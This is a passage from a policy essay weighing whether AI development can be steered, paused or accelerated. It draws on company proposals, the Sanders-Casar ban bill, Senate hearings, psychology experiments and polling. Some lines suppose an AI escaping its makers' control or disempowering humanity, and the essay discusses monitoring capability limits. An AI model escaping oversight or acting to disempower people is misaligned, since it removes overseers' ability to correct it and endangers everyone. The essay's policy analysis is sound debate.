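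Critics doubt that the plan is strong enough, and they distrust its sponsor. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, said the proposals would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. Companies could then continue dangerously with official approval. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about risk assessments, which he thinks a company could easily game.

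The objection about judging models applies mainly to the second and fifth principles. A waiting period is a cruder rule, since a regulator has to decide only whether a model is much more capable than the last one, not how dangerous it is. This makes the wait easier to enforce than a safety standard, although a company might avoid triggering it by releasing many small improvements.

The lawyer Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, likes most of Amodei's essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to act on it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has said that advocating for these principles will be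 one of his top priorities, so Congress may learn in 2027 whether Anthropic would support such a bill.

### Limits on intelligence

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, company president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI. It says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

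Amodei's waiting period limits how fast each model can help build the next, whereas OpenAI would set a level that no model may pass until developers show they can reliably monitor it. Even an AI with the same goals as its makers might escape their control if they could no longer understand it.

OpenAI would measure the level partly by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed on 22 November. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

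perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigned the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and plans to publish its own progress on it. A developer can measure perplexity throughout training, but the result depends on the text chosen for the test. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what made the agents of 2026 dangerous. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, but it hasn't solved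 the harder problem of where to set the limit. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki gave neither a number nor a starting date.

The company argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It evidently believes it can pause alone for a while, but that only a shared rule would last.

### Forbid the destination

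Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do not want to leave the limit to the companies. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy their most advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced and permanent dissolution.

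Several employees of the leading AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

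The ban's sponsors have described its definition of superintelligence in two ways. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale in 2026 meet the first description, but few people would say they meet the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, but a regulator might not discover that ability until someone had built the system. The pause is meant to prevent this by stopping development well before the threshold for superintelligence.

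Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would instead close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Governments would measure and cap the computing power used to train AI, which limits how capable a system becomes, and to run it, which limits how quickly it can act. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.

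Companies now routinely turn chatbots into agents, so going from two properties to three has become a small step. Aguirre's caps on computing power would apply whatever a company called its product, so they would matter more than the definition.

Both plans rest on the belief that people could stop if they decided to. Aguirre thinks that control over AI hardware is concentrated enough for enforcement to work, and that what is missing is political and social will. Amodei objects that a country that stops may hand the future to an authoritarian rival. The bill addresses this by making an international ban the aim of American foreign policy, but it would start the pause at home without waiting for a ban.

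Lifland's plan to pause first and then negotiate is a better answer because it doesn't assume that China will agree. The pause would also show Beijing that Washington is serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The United States would thus take a limited risk to find out whether China would cooperate. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to decide when the talks have failed, and people who stand to gain from racing will want to declare failure early.

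Häggström wants a stop for a reason unrelated to China. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is, and slowing to 50 would not make that safe. His analogy is more about danger than about steering, which shows that some disputes about strategy are not mainly about who is in control. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risk very small, while Häggström thinks developers can't see the dangers well enough for care to help.

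### Prepare, or speed up

The more cautious people who conclude that nobody can steer AI development prepare for whatever comes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling developers becomes less practical as more people become able to build a given system, so society has to avoid harmful uses, defend itself against them and repair the damage. For AI-assisted hacking, this could mean restricting access to the most dangerous tools, fixing software faster and keeping backups so that a hospital can recover from an attack.

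Resilience can appeal even to people who think AI development can be steered to some extent. It makes sense given the evidence that the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, so any limit would delay the risks rather than prevent them permanently. But much of the work falls to governments, which may be no better at preparing for AI than at restraining it. And backups wouldn't protect people from a superintelligent system that was trying to wipe out humanity. Supporters can reply that most harms will be less extreme, and that better-defended hospitals are worth having anyway.

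Effective accelerationism began as an online movement in 2022. Its leading figure was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In early texts, its proponents claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and AI are all part of this process. They concluded that nobody can stop the process, so people should help it along.

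*The Future of AI Is Already Written*, an essay by Mechanize, a company founded in 2025 to automate all work, argues that people discover technology more than they choose it. Its evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently once the earlier discoveries are in place, and that civilisations with no contact with one another each developed farming, cities and writing. The essay concludes that the full automation of work will come whatever anyone prefers, and that the real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

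Independent discovery is good evidence that somebody will eventually invent a useful thing, but much weaker evidence about when. Farming began thousands of years earlier in some places than in others, and even a few years could decide whether AI safety methods are ready. The essay also gives its readers a choice about timing, which means they can affect the speed of development after all.

An accelerationist could answer that speeding up AI is easier than slowing it down. One company can advance the frontier alone, but holding it back requires every company near the front to wait. This asymmetry explains why a single firm might think its efforts worthwhile. It doesn't explain why accelerationists campaign against regulation, since they would have no need to if nobody could slow AI.

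People who feel unable to steer AI may also ask for outside control. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a sense of inevitability and helplessness among people who create AI. She says some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. They have given up on steering from inside a company, so they have a reason to support Sanders or the pacing letter.

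### Acting without knowing

Nobody can be sure whether AI is steerable, so each strategy is a bet. Being wrong costs something different in each case:

| | AI is steerable | AI is not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Act as if it is** | A chance of a better outcome, at the price of some delayed benefits and the risk of steering badly | Wasted effort, or a dangerous race to seize a wheel that doesn't exist |
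| **Act as if it isn't** | A missed chance, and perhaps someone worse at the wheel | Little wasted effort, and more time and money for preparation |

The top-right cell contains two mistakes with very different consequences. People who campaign for a treaty that was never possible have mostly lost time and money, while people who build a frontier company or a national project to control a process that nobody can control have sped up the race.

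Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A strategist thinks that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that successful steering would cut this to 6 per cent, a gain of 4 points. Any attempt costs the equivalent of half a point, in money, staff and delayed products. Racing to the front also adds 3 points of risk if it turns out that the leader can't steer. If p is the probability that the attempt works, the expected gains are:

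- treaty campaign: 4p − 0.5
- race to the front: 4p − 0.5 − 3(1 − p)

The campaign is worthwhile if p is above 12.5 per cent, and the race only if p is above 50 per cent. Two strategists who agree about the danger can therefore choose opposite strategies:

| | Chance that a treaty works | Expected gain from the campaign | Chance that a leader can steer | Expected gain from the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
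| First strategist | 30% | +0.7 | 30% | −1.4 |
| Second strategist | 5% | −0.3 | 60% | +0.7 |

Beliefs about who can steer AI development can lead one person to campaign for a treaty and another to found a laboratory. Strategy also depends on how much steering would lower the risk. Someone who thought it would lower the risk by only 0.4 points wouldn't give up half a point to achieve it, even if success were guaranteed, and would do better to prepare.

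The second strategist's figure of 60 per cent deserves suspicion, because people who found laboratories have to believe they would lead one well, and their investors and employees have reasons to agree. A treaty campaigner can also be overconfident, but in this example the resulting loss is half a point rather than three and a half.

The table also does not show that, for an agreement, p depends partly on strategists' own guesses about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and pessimism about treaties can be self-fulfilling too. If Washington and Beijing both put the chance of a treaty at 10 per cent, neither will think it worth attempting, and both will take the resulting lack of a treaty as proof that they were right.

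## What talk of inevitability does to policy and public opinion

By treating AI development as inevitable, governments can talk themselves out of a treaty and legislators out of a law. In July 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on technology, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared AI to a gold rush. Blumenthal was one of the few people who could have introduced a bill to require a pause, so he was partly predicting his own actions.

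### The Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach marked passages of about three lines each in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped them by theme. The recurring ideas were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is unavoidable, and that American companies' AI promotes American values.

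Some speakers stated the second idea outright. Nvidia's William Dally said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Others took it for granted. Sam Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He did not include the option of not building such a system.

Leach argues that the belief that AI is inevitable narrowed the options. If nobody can stop AI, there is little point in debating whether to slow it, and legislators are left to discuss how to manage it. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for example, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by calling AI inevitable while warning that the wrong rules would hold it back.

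The direction of influence is less clear than she suggests. She presents senators as taking up the industry's ideas, but Senator Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Her list of witnesses is also more mixed than her description of them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She classes eight of the 21 simply as industry and another five as having some present or past tie to it.

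The senators also considered stronger measures. Altman himself suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models. Congress didn't pass that either. Belief in inevitability may explain why a pause got so little attention, but it doesn't easily explain why licensing failed.

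### From texts to decisions

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare manifestos by MIRI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI sooner, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on AI's present harms to marginalised people. These camps agree on very little, but Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three manifestos are deterministic, because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy.

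"Fatalist" is a loose description of the MIRI and DAIR manifestos, because both assume that people can change the outcome. MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", and DAIR says that people can refuse to build harmful systems. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist either. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive when they say that each manifesto offers only one way out, which leaves little room for partial measures.

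In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan suggests how the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable could help bring it about. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research are left short of funding, and the public learns to feel helpless, as if it must leave technology to visionary engineers.

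O'Sullivan doesn't measure any of these steps, though researchers could check each of them, for instance by asking scientists why they changed fields. The step about regulation also has a large exception, since fear of superintelligence has produced the strictest proposals for democratic control of AI, including the Sanders bill.

Textual analysis can show which arguments people used, who used them first and which options nobody raised, but not what legislators would have decided if they had heard different arguments. A senator who opposes regulation for the sake of donors or jobs at home may find it convenient to say that AI is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

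The Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. Policy then concentrated on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. But Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have inspired them, although the new ideas may have helped to tighten them later.

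In this case the story of a race led officials to impose a restriction, but it can also be used to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening its developers with European-style rules. An official who believes in the race can favour export controls, deregulation at home, or both.

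### How people respond to certainty

Psychologists have studied how people react when an outcome starts to look certain, though not to test AI policy. Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people differing accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons* (2002), they report that Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's victory more desirable as it seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. The preferences of people without a party didn't shift. In a second experiment, with 203 students and a possible change in tuition fees, they again found the effect only where people had enough at stake.

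In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin surveyed people just before and just after an expected change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it began, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably once he took office. Before a smoking ban in Ontario, smokers said they did about 15 per cent of their smoking in places the ban would cover. After it began, a different group of smokers recalled having done about 8 per cent of their smoking in those places before the ban. All these people had known the change was coming, so its taking effect must have affected them in a way that expecting it had not. If the same holds for AI, people may come to accept it more through using it than through hearing that it is inevitable.

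Calling an outcome nearly certain can even backfire. In a 2012 experiment by Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons, people who read that a lower speed limit was definitely coming liked it more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably come but might not liked it less. A claim that AI is almost impossible to stop could therefore provoke resistance.

The theory of compensatory control holds that people who feel powerless put more faith in outside powers that seem to keep the world in order. In *God and the Government* (2008), Kay and colleagues asked participants to recall a good event that they either had or hadn't controlled. Those who recalled an event beyond their control expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, people who recalled such an event defended their country's political system more strongly. In data from 67 countries, people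 who felt less control over their lives also tended to want the government to take more responsibility.

The result about God didn't hold up well. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Recalling a lack of control didn't increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe in such a God more, but Dutch people who felt that way didn't. The new study didn't retest the result about government, but it casts some doubt on that result too, because both results depend on the same way of making people feel powerless.

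Even if the theory is right, it is hard to say what it implies for AI. Someone who feels powerless and turns to the government might support stricter regulation, or might assume that officials are already handling the problem and stop pressing them. The experiments on certainty apply to AI a little better. But people know what a tuition fee or a new president is, and they may not come to like AI in the same way if they think it could kill them.

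### What the public wants and expects

If talk of inevitability has made Americans accept the pace of AI, the effect is too small to see in the polls. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about the pace of AI development. Fox News asked voters a similar question in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives figures for September from an AP-NORC poll of adults.

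| Survey date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49% | 30% | 3% | 19% |
| January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The wording and the answer options differed, so the rise since 2023 is only approximate. The rise also doesn't show that talk of inevitability has no effect, because AI became much more capable over the same years and people might have objected even more without such talk.

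Most people want AI slowed but not stopped. In the 2023 survey, 71 per cent supported regulation that slows development. About 69 per cent supported a six-month pause, though that question presented arguments for a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference among 2,051 adults surveyed that September. Most of them also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slows down too.

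Voters' priorities are clearer in polls that make them choose between options. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the advocacy group AIPI, found that 66 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI, while 21 per cent preferred the ban. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63 per cent preferred the ban and 17 per cent preferred no regulation.

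Pollsters rarely ask whether people think anyone could slow AI down. The closest question is in the Fox News poll, where 36 per cent were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39 per cent in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that even fewer Americans, 27 per cent, trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Yet about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Evidently many people want the government to do this but don't expect it to succeed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the pollsters' reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

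Beliefs about China may matter as much as beliefs about Washington. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said China was ahead in AI, while only 12 per cent said the United States was. Most published estimates put China months behind. People who think their country is losing won't necessarily oppose restraint. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested arguments on voters, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

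The Chinese public may be less of an obstacle to regulating AI than Americans suppose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, finds the most support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States. But the survey question was only whether AI "requires regulation", and the Chinese government doesn't need the public's agreement to keep racing to develop AI.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells some people AI is inevitable, or that a race makes restraint futile, and then measures their support for regulation. GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one of the closest, an experiment with 2,000 Americans. Some participants read a call to stay ahead of China, others a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and others a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common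 humanity. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for more military spending on AI by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead did little, perhaps because people had heard it before. All the participants had read that an arms race was beginning, and the questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, not regulation.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) measured support for restrictions and found that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more willing to halt AI development altogether. So a short text can change opinions about stopping AI, at least for as long as a survey lasts. The same experiment could test the effect of talk of inevitability if people instead read a text that called AI development inevitable.

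### "Somebody must be in charge"

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that someone capable is in charge. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Steven Shepherd and Kay describe five studies of complicated issues such as energy and the economy. People who felt they didn't understand an issue felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more to deal with the issue, and were less willing to learn about the issue themselves. AI is at least as hard to understand, but the low confidence reported in the Fox News poll suggests that few Americans are complacent about the government's handling of it.

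Experts can make this mistake too. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. A group of them replied the next year, in a letter for the British Academy, that many able people had each done their own job properly, but nobody had put together the risks to the system as a whole, and most people had believed that the financial wizards had found clever new ways to manage them. AI could go wrong in the same way if a regulator assumes that a laboratory's evaluators would have caught any serious danger, while the evaluators assume that the regulator would step in if they missed one.

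The other danger is to blame the direction of AI on people secretly steering it. O'Sullivan comes close to this when he calls the shift in discussion from present harms to future catastrophe "neither accidental nor benign". Some executives surely benefit from that shift, but competition would push a sincere successor in much the same direction, so replacing them might change little. Such suspicion also makes agreements harder to reach. If Chinese officials believe, as *Global Times* wrote, that the American call for a slowdown is a scheme to hold China back, they will treat a genuine offer as a trick.

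There is only weak evidence that feeling powerless makes people believe in conspiracies. Some psychologists think it does, which would mean that talk of inevitability encourages such beliefs. But a 2020 meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found that lowering people's sense of control in experiments had no overall effect on their belief in conspiracies.

### When a prediction changes its own truth

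A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast that nobody will slow AI down can affect whether anybody does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on the number of others each person waits for. Suppose there are five AI companies. B will slow down if it expects at least one other company to, C if it expects at least two, D three, and E all four. They all know one another's rules. The result then depends on company A:

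| When A slows down | What happens |
|---|---|
| Whatever the others do | All five slow down |
| Only if it expects at least one other to | All five or none, depending on what they expect |
| Never | None slows down |

In the first case, B can count on A, C can count on A and B, and so on up to E. In the last case, E can never have the four companions it needs, so it carries on. D then has fewer than the three it needs, so C has fewer than the two it needs, and B is left with none. A prediction makes no difference in either case.

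In the middle case, a forecast can determine the outcome. If a respected forecaster says that no company will slow down and the companies believe her, none of them will, and her forecast will come true. If she had said that all five would slow down and they had believed her, that forecast would have come true too.

It isn't clear which case describes AI. Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks without waiting for a promise from anyone, so at least one company is like A in the first row when the sacrifice is small. There may be no such company for a long pause, and some company or government might refuse no matter what the others did.

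Expectations about other people can also be badly wrong. For a 2024 study, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. While 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight it, respondents guessed on average that only 43 per cent of people in their country would. Nobody has shown that AI researchers or officials underestimate one another in this way. If they do, the pacing letter that 1,134 employees signed in July may have been useful simply because it showed them how many others would sign.

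Forecasters still don't have to pretend to be hopeful. A bystander who says that nobody will slow down may just be describing what other people will do. But a senator or chief executive who says so is describing a group they belong to, so it is fair to ask what they would do if the others agreed to slow down. Blumenthal told the hearing that a pause wouldn't happen, but he didn't tell it whether he would have voted for one.
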